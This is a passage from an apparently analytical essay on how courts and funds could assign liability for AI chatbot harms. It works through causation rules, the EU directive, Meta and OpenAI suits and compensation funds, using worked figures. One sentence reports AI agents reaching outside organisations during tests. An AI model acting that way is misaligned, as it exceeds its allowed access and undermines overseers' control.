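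A maker could, for example, show that the patient told his doctor that his neighbours were spying on him a month before he installed the app. It could re-run his messages and show that a version with the safeguard gives similar replies, though this would only answer a claim about the missing safeguard. A holdout trial in which people with similar conversations went to hospital equally often with either version would be stronger evidence. His lost sleep would be much weaker evidence, because the chatbot may have kept him awake. Under Article 13, someone else's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the maker owes, although the patient's own fault may.

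The directive also offers a defence if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect. For software, the relevant period includes the whole time the maker controls it, for example by being able to update it. A company that keeps running a chatbot after doctors have described chatbot-related psychosis will find the defence difficult to use. The defence may not be available in Finland, because the Finnish draft does not include it.

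### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission originally planned a second law for claims based on negligence. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as the AI Liability Directive, would have covered developers, professional users and other people at fault. According to an explanation reproduced by EUbusiness, a victim relying on its "presumption of causality" would have had to show that someone had broken a duty relevant to the harm and that a link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely.

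The presumption covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output, a limit criticised in comments circulated in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. The victim still had to prove that the output caused the damage. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if proving the link between fault and output was excessively difficult.

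In the earlier example of a skipped safety test, this would have raised the patient's probability only from 9% to 15%. The think tank cep also points out that the proposal excluded AI that merely gave someone information for a decision, so it might not have helped a patient whose doctor relied on software and missed a tumour.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. National fault law therefore governs many claims that fall outside product liability, such as those against a hospital for using a sound product carelessly. The opacity of AI can make it prohibitively expensive for these victims to identify who is liable and prove their case (Council of the EU, 2024). A rejected job applicant has another option, because EU equality laws already shift part of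 the burden of proof in discrimination cases.

Technology trade associations had opposed the proposal as unnecessary alongside the new product liability rules. Some businesses consider the presumptions in those rules too vague. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, wants the Commission to issue guidance on Article 10. Januschewsky thinks the directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms that build their own software. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, had wanted lawmakers to go further and reverse the burden of proof.

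Businesses are right that two courts could read "likely" very differently, and guidance might help until the Court of Justice rules. BEUC's proposal would be simpler for consumers, but it would bring back the overpayment that comes with fully reversing the burden of proof.

The withdrawn proposal came up again in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked for a law that also covers testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the renewed interest with recent incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations during tests. In such cases the logs may show what the agent did, and the dispute is more often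 about who was at fault. The 2022 proposal would help more in those cases than it would have helped the chatbot's patients.

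## Paying in proportion to the probability of causation

The presumptions in the European directive can help a patient win, but the patient still receives either full damages or nothing. Under proportional liability, every claimant receives full damages multiplied by the probability of causation. A patient with losses of $1 million and a 23% probability of causation would get about $230,000.

The best-known argument for this rule is David Rosenberg's *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984). He wrote about products such as asbestos and DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. People harmed by these products often could not prove causation, and separate trials cost too much for lawyers to take their cases. Rosenberg wanted each manufacturer to pay for the share of all injuries that its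 product caused. Courts would hear the claims together and award standard amounts from a schedule.

### What the chatbot's maker would pay

Suppose that each admission leads to $1 million in damages, instead of the $50,000 used earlier.

| | Relative risk 1.3 | Relative risk 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions observed | 260 | 500 |
| Admissions the chatbot caused | 60 | 300 |
| Harm the chatbot caused | $60 million | $300 million |
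| Maker pays under the all-or-nothing rule | $0 | $500 million |
| Maker pays under the proportional rule | $60 million | $300 million |
| Each patient gets under the proportional rule | $231,000 | $600,000 |

The proportional bill equals the harm in both columns, which affects the maker's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose that, at a relative risk of 1.3, the maker could prevent all 60 excess admissions with a new safeguard costing $40 million. The safeguard is worth adding because it prevents $60 million of harm. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the maker pays no damages with or without it, so adding it would lose the maker $40 million. Under the proportional rule, the maker saves $60 million in damages and comes out $20 million ahead.

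*Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1985) develops the general theory. If the probability of causation is always below the threshold, a company escapes liability every time and has too little reason to be careful. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997), a survey of the economics, reports that later writers called this the problem of "recurring misses".

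The all-or-nothing rule can also make a maker spend too much on safety. Suppose the relative risk is 2.5 and a safeguard would cut admissions from 500 to 400. The relative risk would fall to 2, all the claimants would lose, and the maker's bill would drop from $500 million to nothing. Under strict liability, the maker would be willing to spend up to $500 million to prevent $100 million of harm. After that, it would have no financial reason to prevent the other 200 excess admissions. Under the proportional rule, the same safeguard saves the maker $100 million, which equals the harm prevented.

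Shavell's analysis also covers whether a company should offer the product at all. Suppose the chatbot with a relative risk of 2.5 is worth $400 million a year, and the maker earns all of that. The chatbot is worth keeping because its value exceeds the $300 million of harm it causes, but a strictly liable maker facing a $500 million bill would withdraw it.

David Kaye, a law professor, had reached the opposite conclusion about the two rules in 1982. He asked which rule produces the smaller total error, counting overpayments and underpayments equally. For the 260 patients, the all-or-nothing rule underpays 60 people by $1 million each, a total error of $60 million. The proportional rule underpays those 60 by about $769,000 each and overpays the other 200 by about $231,000 each, a total error of about $92 million.

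Kaye's arithmetic is right, but he took the number of injuries as given. That is reasonable for a one-off accident but much less convincing for a company that faces the same kind of claim every year and can change its product in response. The $92 million error under proportional payment is spread among patients and still leaves the maker paying the right total, whereas the $60 million error under the all-or-nothing rule is all in the maker's favor.

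### Market share in the DES cases

Courts have adopted versions of this idea in a few settings. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that DES had given her a bladder tumour and precancerous growths. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken.

In a 4–3 decision written by Justice Stanley Mosk, the California Supreme Court held that if Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would owe a share of her damages equal to its market share. A company would owe nothing if it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

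The court did not say how large a substantial share had to be, but in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) it held that 10% of the market was not enough. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), it confirmed that each company owes only its own share, so a woman who sues companies that together hold 70% of the market recovers 70% of her damages.

Justice Richardson objected in *Sindell* that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. Mosk answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused. This is close to Rosenberg's reasoning, but in *Sindell*, as in *Summers*, the question was who had caused the harm, whereas the chatbot may not have harmed a given patient at all.

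Gold sees no general reason to treat an alternative cause differently just because it did not come from a named defendant. He is right about incentives, since a maker that pays for its share of the harm has the right reason to prevent it in either case. But if DES caused Sindell's illness, some DES company owed her compensation, whereas nobody owed anything to the 200 patients who would have gone to hospital anyway.

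### Several chatbots with different risks

Claimants will need to rely on market share less often for chatbots than for DES, because an account usually shows which product someone used. They could need it if an app's developer switched among several companies' models without keeping records. Market share would then be a poor guide to the probability that a given company's model caused the harm, because the models may not be equally dangerous, whereas every DES company used the same formula.

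Suppose that the million users and 260 admissions belong to three chatbots, and nobody can tell which patient used which one:

| Chatbot | Users | Expected admissions | Excess | Relative risk | Pays by market share | Harm it caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.1 | $30 million | $10 million |
| B | 300,000 | 60 | 18 | 1.3 | $18 million | $18 million |
| C | 200,000 | 40 | 32 | 1.8 | $12 million | $32 million |

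Chatbot A is the safest per user, but its maker pays for three times the harm it caused, while C's maker pays for less than half the harm C caused. C's maker also has too little reason to improve it. If the maker could prevent all 32 of C's excess admissions for $10 million, the total bill would fall by $32 million, but it would save only its 20% share, or $6.4 million. The other two makers would save the rest. Ben-Shahar describes a similar free-rider problem even among companies whose products are equally risky.

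The court could instead divide the bill according to each chatbot's excess admissions. That would require a separate study of each chatbot, with smaller groups and therefore less certain results. With comparison groups of the same size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.7 for C and from about 0.8 to 1.4 for A, so the study would not show convincingly that A had harmed anyone. The court would also have to decide whether to measure each maker's market by users, hours or messages.

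If a patient used two chatbots, the chatbots' effects may multiply, as those of asbestos and smoking do. With the earlier figures of 80% and 90%, two defendants who each paid a share of the damages equal to their probability of causation would together pay 170%. A court would have to scale these payments down, and Ben-Shahar reports that scholars have not agreed on one correct way to divide the overlap.

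### Losing a chance of survival

Some courts award partial damages in medical cases by treating the patient's lost chance of survival as the injury. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had failed to order tests that might have found a man's stomach cancer while it was still curable. The jury put his chance of survival in 1995 at 37.5%. He would probably have died even with good care, so under the ordinary rule his estate would have received nothing for his death. The Massachusetts court held that the chance itself had value and that the doctor had taken it from him. The estate received 37.5% of $875,000, or about $328,000, plus damages for pain and suffering (Quimbee's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*).

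Medical Economics notes that the court called this a theory of injury, not of causation, and limited it to medical malpractice. The limit makes some sense, because patients see doctors to improve an uncertain chance. A chatbot sold as therapy might come close to that situation, but a general chatbot would not. Other courts have rejected the theory even for medical malpractice, including Florida's highest court in 1984 and the House of Lords in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005).

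The Massachusetts rule also reduces damages only when the claimant would otherwise get nothing. Under the state's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, jurors consider the lost chance only if they find that the doctor's negligence did not cause the death. A claimant who proves causation on the ordinary standard still gets full damages. Under the same approach, the chatbot's maker would pay $60 million at a relative risk of 1.3 and $500 million at 2.5. Rosenberg's rule would reduce damages at 2.5 as well.

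The court's formula also has a mathematical problem. It subtracts the patient's chance of survival after the mistake from the chance before it. This works if the chance falls to zero. But suppose a mistake reduces the chance from 40% to 10% for each of 100 patients. Deaths rise from 60 to 90, so the mistake caused 30 of the 90 deaths, or 33%. The formula gives each family only 30% of full damages.

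Gentry argues in *Damned Causation* that courts should use the share of harmed patients whom proper care would have saved, which is the same as the excess fraction. For rare harms, this produces a very different award from the Massachusetts formula. The chatbot raised each user's risk of admission from 200 to 260 in a million, or by 0.006 percentage points, so each hospitalised patient would receive $60 under the Massachusetts formula and about $231,000 under the proportional rule.

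### *Barker v. Corus* and what Parliament did next

Britain briefly divided damages for mesothelioma according to risk. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer liable under the *Fairchild* rule owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created, so an employer responsible for a fifth of the risk would pay a fifth of the damages.

Many of the other employers had gone out of business by the time their workers fell ill, often without a traceable insurer. A dying worker might have to find and sue several companies and still receive only part of the damages. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma less than three months later. Under the Compensation Act 2006, any liable employer owes the whole sum and can try to recover the others' shares from them.

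The reversal covers only mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v. Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man who had worked with asbestos for several employers died of lung cancer. The six employers his family sued were responsible for 35.2% of his exposure, so together they paid 35.2% of the damages. But both sides accepted that asbestos had probably caused the cancer, whereas the chatbot's patients can't prove that it probably caused their harm.

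Parliament's reasons do not apply as easily to the chatbot. The shortfall in a mesothelioma worker's damages was usually another employer's missing share, whereas most of the shortfall in a chatbot patient's damages reflects the 77% probability that the chatbot made no difference. Still, British politicians refused to accept partial payment for sympathetic victims, and they might react the same way to a family that received 23% of its losses after a suicide.

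### Paying for the risk before anyone is hurt

Sixty dollars is far too little to compensate someone for a hospital admission, but it is the right price for the added risk. If the maker paid $60 to each of its million users, it would pay $60 million in total, which equals the harm it can expect to cause.

Rosenberg's *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* (1996) describes claims of this kind as a demand for an insurance premium. These claims are most useful when a disease takes decades to appear, since the company may have no money left by then. Psychiatric admissions can follow within months of starting to use a chatbot, so there is usually less reason to sue early. The claims would be better suited to slow harms, such as years of growing dependence on a companion app.

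If the users kept the money, more than 999,000 people who never went to hospital would get $60 each, and so would the 60 people whom the chatbot had seriously harmed. The money would do more good if it bought insurance. But the insurer, like the court, could not tell which 60 of the 260 patients the chatbot had harmed. It would have to pay all 260 about $231,000 each, the same as under the proportional rule.

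American courts have mostly refused to award damages for risk alone. In *Mauro v. Raymark* (1989), New Jersey's highest court allowed damages for a future disease only if the claimant would probably get it. Courts are more willing to make a defendant pay for medical monitoring, meaning regular tests that could catch a disease early. The same New Jersey court allowed this in *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987) for residents exposed to toxic chemicals, even though nobody could quantify their added risk. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), however, the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for monitoring to a railway worker who had been exposed to asbestos but had no symptoms.

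For a chatbot, the equivalent might be regular mental health checks. If these cost $100 per user, checking all million users would cost $100 million, more than the $60 million of harm. But if all the harm fell on 100,000 heavy users, as in the earlier example, checking only them would cost $10 million and would save money if it prevented more than ten admissions. Monitoring also avoids much of the dispute over causation, because treatment helps a user who is becoming ill whatever the cause.

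### Most of the money goes to people the chatbot did not hurt

Under the proportional rule, all 260 patients get the same amount, so about $46 million of the $60 million goes to the 200 whom the chatbot did not harm. The other 60 share about $14 million and bear 77% of their losses. If a lawyer takes a third, each is left with about $154,000 for a $1 million loss.

Gifford (2006) has a more general objection to abandoning proof of individual causation. That proof, together with proof of wrongdoing, used to determine who was entitled to compensation and who had to pay. Workers' compensation laws dropped both requirements but set new limits by statute. Courts did not adopt similar limits when they relaxed causation in tort law.

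Rosenberg would reply that people should judge the system from the position they were in before anyone fell ill, when no user knew who would be among the 60. He argues that rational people in that position would choose collective treatment because it deters harm better and wastes less on legal costs. This is a good argument for how much the maker should pay. It is less convincing as a reason to give an unharmed patient $231,000, and it is weaker still for people who never chose to use the AI, such as job applicants.

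Evidence about individual patients can direct more of the money to those who were harmed without changing the total. In the earlier example, the chatbot suggested the delusion first in 50 cases and caused 30 of those admissions. Those 50 patients would each get 60% of their damages, or $600,000. The chatbot also caused 30 of the other 210 admissions, so those patients would each get about 14%, or $143,000. The maker would still pay $60 million, but the amount reaching the patients the chatbot harmed would rise from about $14 million to about $22 million.

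This works only if the court sees the transcripts that weaken patients' claims as well as those that support them. If the 50 patients showed theirs, and the other 210 withheld theirs and claimed the average of 23%, the maker would pay about $78 million. A court should therefore require transcripts from everyone, or reduce the payment to people who could produce one but don't.

### Small claims and crowded courts

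A proportional rule could bring many weak claims to court. At a relative risk of 1.01, a patient with $1 million in losses could claim about $9,900. Ben-Shahar expects higher administrative costs because courts would hear more claims, each with more defendants. Courts would also have to estimate the exact probability instead of deciding only whether it was above 50%.

Rosenberg (1987), in *Class Actions for Mass Torts*, worried about the opposite problem, that many people would not be able to sue at all. A lawyer paid a share of the winnings will find a claim much less attractive if the court has already reduced it to match the probability of causation. The defendant also has an advantage in separate trials, because it can prepare its evidence once and reuse it. If an expert case on the invented chatbot costs $2 million to prepare, the maker can spread that over all the patients, at about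 $7,700 each, while a single claimant would have to spend nearly nine times what she could win.

A class action, in which one case decides the claims of everyone affected, deals with both problems. The court would hear the epidemiology once, and the 260 patients could pay for a $2 million expert case out of $60 million. A class action would help even more with job rejections. In the earlier hiring example, 9,900 rejected women each had about a 4% chance of having lost a place on the shortlist. If a place was worth $10,000, each claim would be worth about $404, too little to sue for alone, but together the claims would be worth $4 million.

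American judges have often refused to let class actions do this. In 1990 a federal appeals court stopped a trial judge from using averages to decide causation and damages for a large group of asbestos claimants. In 1995 another court rejected a class action against blood-product makers, who had won 12 of the first 13 individual trials. Rosenberg (2002) argues in *Decoupling Deterrence and Compensation Functions in Mass Tort Class Actions* that the usual presumption against such class actions has no empirical support. But a company can reasonably object to letting one jury's view of a disputed study decide every claim. The coordinated ChatGPT suits in San Francisco share a judge, which saves some costs, but each family still has its own claim.

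A minimum threshold, such as a relative risk of 1.2, would also exclude tiny risks, but it would bring back recurring misses below that threshold. A chatbot with 10 million users and a relative risk of 1.19 would cause 380 admissions a year, and its maker would pay nothing. A threshold based on the quality of the evidence would be better than one based on the size of the effect.

### When the estimate is wrong

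Under the proportional rule, damages depend on the exact relative risk, whereas the all-or-nothing rule only requires the court to decide whether it is above 2. The confidence interval for the invented study, 1.08 to 1.56, corresponds to damages of about $19 million to $93 million, even before anyone argues about confounding or prevented admissions.

However, a small error changes the bill much less under the proportional rule. With 390 admissions against an expected 200, the relative risk is 1.95 and the all-or-nothing bill is zero. With 410 admissions, the relative risk is 2.05 and the all-or-nothing bill is $410 million. The proportional bill would rise only from $190 million to $210 million.

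A biased study is a more serious problem. The maker of the harmless chatbot that merely attracted distressed users would pay $60 million, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule it would pay nothing. A class action would not fix this, because it would apply the same mistake to everyone at once. A threshold based on careful control of confounding would help, but confounding is hardest to rule out when effects are small. The proportional rule also gives claimants less reason to look for better evidence about their own cases, since they can collect something without it.

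### Credit for the harm a chatbot prevents

In the earlier example, a chatbot caused 100 hospital admissions and prevented 40. A court that used the excess fraction would make the maker pay $60 million, which automatically gives the maker credit for the 40 admissions the chatbot prevented. If the claimants can prove the true figures, the maker pays $100 million, with no credit.

Giving makers no credit for the admissions they prevent can discourage useful changes. Suppose a new feature would prevent another 30 admissions but cause 10 new ones. Its maker would owe $10 million more if it had to pay for every admission it caused. If it paid only for the net excess, it would owe $20 million less, in line with the overall drop of 20 admissions.

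But under full credit, injured people get less because the product helped someone else. Tort law does not normally allow this. A surgeon who kills a patient through careless treatment still owes compensation for the death, even if he saved nine others. In the earlier example of a city where driverless taxis prevented 70 injuries and caused 20, full credit would leave the 20 injured people with nothing, even if each could use the vehicle logs to prove what had happened.

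Neither a class action nor a threshold resolves this conflict between good incentives and fairness to the injured. A workable compromise is for the defendant to pay in full, without credit, when individual evidence shows that the product caused someone's injury, and to pay for the net excess when the court has only group figures. The taxi passengers would recover in full if they could prove a defect or carelessness, and the chatbot's patients would share $60 million.

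## Public claims and compensation funds

A court can divide $60 million among 260 patients only if it is willing to combine their claims, and American courts have often refused. Two other routes don't require identifying who was harmed. A government can sue over what the harm cost the whole population, or a fund can pay everyone who meets fixed criteria.

### British Columbia's tobacco law

Canadian provinces pay for most hospital care, so they bear much of the cost of smoking. British Columbia's *Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act* (2000) lets the province sue cigarette makers to recover that cost. The claim is the province's own, whether or not any smoker has sued.

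When the province claims for a whole population, it has to prove three things on the balance of probabilities, the Canadian term for the preponderance standard:

- The maker breached a duty it owed to people who were, or might be, exposed to the product.
- That type of product can cause or contribute to disease.
- The maker's product was on sale in the province during the breach.

The court must then presume that these people would not have been exposed without the breach, and that the exposure caused or contributed to disease in some of them. The court works out the total cost of treating that disease, and each maker pays in proportion to its market share. A maker can reduce the amount it owes by proving that its breach did not lead to the exposure or the disease.

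So the province has to prove general causation, but nobody has to prove specific causation, and the province doesn't have to name any patients. The makers generally can't demand individual medical records, though the court can give them an anonymous sample large enough for statistical analysis. The Act also makes population studies admissible as evidence of both causation and cost, including in lawsuits brought by smokers themselves.

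The tobacco companies argued that the law reached beyond the province's borders, interfered with judicial independence and violated the rule of law. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected all three arguments in *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd* (2005), confirming that a province may pass such a law without deciding whether it is good policy. The Court reasoned that judges still weigh the evidence and decide who is liable, even if the legislature has moved part of the burden of proof. It also found that the constitution does not forbid laws that give the government special advantages in a civil case, and that the companies would still get a fair trial.

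The province sued 14 companies and organisations on the day the Act came into force in January 2001. The case never produced a judgment on the total cost. In March 2025, a court approved a nationwide settlement in which three manufacturers agreed to pay C$32.5 billion, most of it to the provinces and territories.

### What a province could recover for the chatbot

Suppose British Columbia had the same law for chatbots, and each psychiatric admission cost the province $20,000. The 260 admissions would cost $5.2 million, but the province could recover only the $1.2 million for the 60 excess cases that resulted from the chatbot. A relative risk of 1.3 would be enough to recover that amount, provided the study behind it was sound.

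The net excess also suits a government's claim better than a patient's. If the chatbot caused 100 admissions and prevented 40, the province paid for 60 more than it otherwise would have. It has no reason to object to deducting the 40 prevented admissions, because it saved the cost of treating them.

The presumption about exposure fits chatbots less well. Many smokers might never have started if cigarette makers had been honest about the risks. But if the chatbot maker's only breach was leaving out a safeguard, most people would have used the chatbot anyway. The maker could try to prove this, and a court might then reduce the bill to $800,000, which covers only the 40 admissions that the safeguard would have prevented.

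None of this money would have to go to the patients. They would still need their own claims for lost earnings and suffering, and would still start at 23%.

### The bill that would have covered everyone else

In 2024, British Columbia's government tried to extend the tobacco model to almost any business. The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Public Health Accountability and Cost Recovery Act* (2024), known as Bill 12, counted services as products, so a chatbot would clearly have qualified as a product. It also counted mental injury, addiction and "problematic product use" as illnesses. The province's first target was social media, according to *B.C. Tables Cost Recovery Legislation to Sue Corporate Wrongdoers*, a note on the bill by the law firm Blakes.

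Bill 12 would have improved on the tobacco law by making each company pay in proportion to its contribution to the illness, with market share as only one factor the court could consider. A similar rule for AI would avoid charging the maker of the safest of several chatbots the most just because that chatbot had the most users.

Other parts of the bill went too far. Under a second route, the province would not have had to prove that a product can cause illness. It would have had to prove only a breach of duty that exposed people to a risk, and the court would then have presumed that the breach made some of them ill. A minister could also have issued a certificate that was "conclusive proof" of what the treatment cost. If the minister certified $5.2 million for all 260 patients, the maker could still argue that it had harmed only 60 of them, but the bill did not make clear how a court should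 separate that argument from the certified figure.

The government paused the bill on 23 April 2024 while it negotiated with Meta, Snap, TikTok and X, according to the law firm Cassels. McCarthy Tétrault's *British Columbia introduces vaping cost recovery legislation* reports that the legislature never enacted it. The province has since returned to legislating one product at a time. Torys' *British Columbia enacts Bill 24 to recoup vaping-related health care costs* (2025) describes a vaping law from December 2025, modelled on the tobacco and opioid laws.

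### *New Mexico v. Meta*

American states have mostly used existing laws. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023, and the case led to two large awards, each under a different test of causation.

A jury made the first award in March 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, explains how the jury reached it. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The state therefore had to show that Meta's failure to disclose the risks properly led minors to use the platforms,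 but not that using them made anyone ill.

A penalty like this can be far larger or smaller than the harm. Suppose the invented chatbot's maker falsely advertised that it had tested for problems with delusions, and 100,000 users signed up because of that. At $5,000 each, the penalty would be $500 million, while the harm would be $60 million if each admission leads to $1 million in damages. The penalty would be the same even if the chatbot had caused no hospital admissions, so it works well for punishing deception but poorly for making a company pay for the injuries it causes.

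The second award was for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as clean air. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, which must stop the pollution and clean up the damage but doesn't have to treat unrelated illnesses in the community. Judge Bryan Biedscheid accepted the comparison in August 2026 but used it against Meta, treating psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution.

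For this claim, the state did have to link the platforms to the harm, but only across the population. The judge asked whether Meta had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among young people in the state. Zachary Ward, one of the state's experts, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and the medical literature to estimate that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media.

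If nearly all of these children used social media, that figure corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.27, slightly lower than the invented chatbot's. A child who relied on that figure alone would lose an individual claim under the doubling rule, but in the state's claim it helped justify an order for hundreds of millions of dollars.

Ward adjusted his estimate for the other influences that the survey had recorded, but unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use social media more. His 21% figure covers social media as a whole, and American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more often than Meta's platforms. The judge found Ward more thorough than Meta's expert and held that other companies' contributions did not excuse Meta. Even without such percentages, he thought it highly probable that Meta's methods would increase anxiety, depression and lack of sleep.

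New Mexico sought $3.7 billion from Meta, according to Claims Journal's *New Mexico Seeks $3.7B, Changes to Meta Platforms in Youth Harm Trial* (2026). An expert for the state proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge decided that a programme that long would go beyond treating existing harms. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, which will cover five years, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Of this, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million is for screening and assessment.

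Like medical monitoring, treatment can help a depressed girl whether or not Instagram caused her depression, but she gets no compensation for what she has already suffered.

Neither award is final. Meta said it would appeal the jury's verdict, and PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the company will also appeal the judge's ruling, which includes restrictions on its AI chatbots.

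### The suits against OpenAI

Florida has also sued OpenAI, but the case has not reached a verdict. Under Florida's consumer-protection statute, the state must show that a practice was unfair or likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It can then seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without proving that the violation caused an injury. The statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, so the families of people who were harmed would have to sue separately.

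A nuisance claim over chatbots would be harder to prove than New Mexico's. The judge there had a statewide survey and years of research on social media, while nobody has a comparable estimate of how many psychiatric admissions chatbots cause.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge that February. The province accuses the company of failing to tell the police about threats made on its platform (Omid 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*), and says that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province compares the case to its tobacco, opioid and vaping suits, but the causal question is different. Whether a call would have prevented the shooting is an ordinary but-for question about one event, and an estimate of excess cases would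 not help to answer it.

### A table of presumed vaccine injuries

A fund can also compensate people without a lawsuit. The best-known American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each vaccine dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, funds the program.

The programme's table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each injury must begin. If a listed injury begins within that period, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves that something else did. In 2017, the government added Guillain-Barré syndrome, the nerve disease from the swine flu cases, to the table for seasonal flu vaccines, with a period of 3 to 42 days after vaccination.

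That entry pays many people whom the vaccine did not harm. Between 10 and 20 people in a million develop the disease in an ordinary year, or one or two in any 40 days. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that any extra risk from the vaccine is about one or two cases per million doses. Roughly half of the patients who qualify would therefore have fallen ill anyway. The time limit still raises the share of qualifying patients whom the vaccine harmed, because over a full year the same one or two extra cases would increase the total by only about 10%.

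Someone whose injury is not in the table can still claim, but must prove causation to the ordinary standard. Many of these cases settle. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that about 60% of the programme's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

A time limit would be much less useful for a chatbot that people use every day, but the table could rely on transcripts instead. It could list any psychiatric admission in which the chatbot had suggested the patient's central delusion before the patient mentioned it. On the earlier figures, the fund would then pay 50 patients, 30 of whom the chatbot had harmed. Another 30 patients harmed by the chatbot would fall outside the table and have to prove causation themselves.

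### The 99% rule for nuclear workers

In 2000, Congress set up a more generous scheme for people who developed cancer after working on American nuclear weapons. Government scientists estimate each worker's radiation dose, and a computer program calculates the probability that the radiation caused the cancer. Because the dose and the risk per dose are both uncertain, the program produces a range of probabilities. The worker qualifies if the upper 99% credibility limit, which the true probability has only a 1% chance of exceeding, is at least 50%. A successful worker normally gets $150,000 plus medical care.

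So a worker with a central estimate of 23% might be paid or might not, depending on how uncertain the estimate is. We can apply the same rule to the chatbot. A 50% probability of causation corresponds to a relative risk of 2, so the upper limit on the relative risk has to reach 2:

Upper limit = RR × exp(2.33 × standard error)

The standard error here measures the uncertainty in the logarithm of the relative risk. For 260 admissions against 200, it is about 0.094, which gives an upper limit of 1.62 and a probability of 38%. With smaller studies, the answer changes:

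| Study | Relative risk | Upper 99% limit | Probability at that limit | Patients paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million people in each group | 1.3 | 1.62 | 38% | None |
| The same, with the standard error doubled to allow for confounding | 1.3 | 2.01 | 50% | All |
| 100,000 people in each group | 1.3 | 2.60 | 61% | All |
| 100,000 people in each group, 20 admissions in both | 1.0 | 2.09 | 52% | All |

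Of the studies in the table, only the best one would result in the fund paying the patients nothing. If the relative risk stays at 1.3, the fund would pay all of them on the basis of any study with fewer than about 260,000 people in each group. In the last row, the researchers found no difference between users and non-users, but the fund would still pay every user who went to hospital.

The rule is easier to defend for nuclear workers. Decades of research, much of it on survivors of the atomic bombs, had already established that radiation causes cancer, so the uncertainty was mostly about the size of the risk. The government had also exposed the workers, often without warning them, and had kept poor records. It pays for the scheme with public money. For some groups whose doses nobody can reconstruct, the scheme presumes that radiation caused a worker's cancer if it is one of 22 listed types.

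An AI fund could borrow that last idea for patients whose logs the maker had deleted. It should not borrow the 99% rule unless good evidence first showed that the chatbot can cause the illness. The rule gives a developer a strong reason to pay for a large study, because if the relative risk is 1.3, a precise estimate would end the payments. However, claimants' lawyers have an equally strong reason to prefer small studies.

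### Funds proposed for AI

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on those that protect savings when a bank fails. The AI industry would pay at least part of the cost. The schemes would compensate people quickly when a lawsuit has little chance of success because the harm was unforeseeable, or because the case would be too expensive or complicated. Ordinary liability would continue alongside them.

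A compensation fund would help people who can't afford to sue, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi are mainly concerned with harms that nobody could have foreseen. A psychiatric crisis after months of conversations about a delusion is no longer hard to foresee. A fund for the 260 patients would need its own rule for causation.

Hilbert suggests three other models for AI harms with several possible contributors:

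- Under American law on polluted land, known as Superfund, each contributor would pay for its share unless it showed that it owed less.
- A tax on each use, as with vaccines, could pay for a fund that presumes causation unless someone disproves it.
- A compulsory insurance pool, like the one for nuclear power stations, could spread the cost across all operators.

All three could raise the money. They would have very different effects on safety, depending on how the fund sets each company's contribution. The three chatbots from the market-share example together caused $60 million of harm among a million users. The fund could charge every maker $60 per user, or it could charge each maker for its own chatbot's excess:

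| Chatbot | Users | Excess cases | Flat charge | Charge based on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 10 | $60 per user | $20 per user |
| B | 300,000 | 18 | $60 per user | $60 per user |
| C | 200,000 | 32 | $60 per user | $160 per user |

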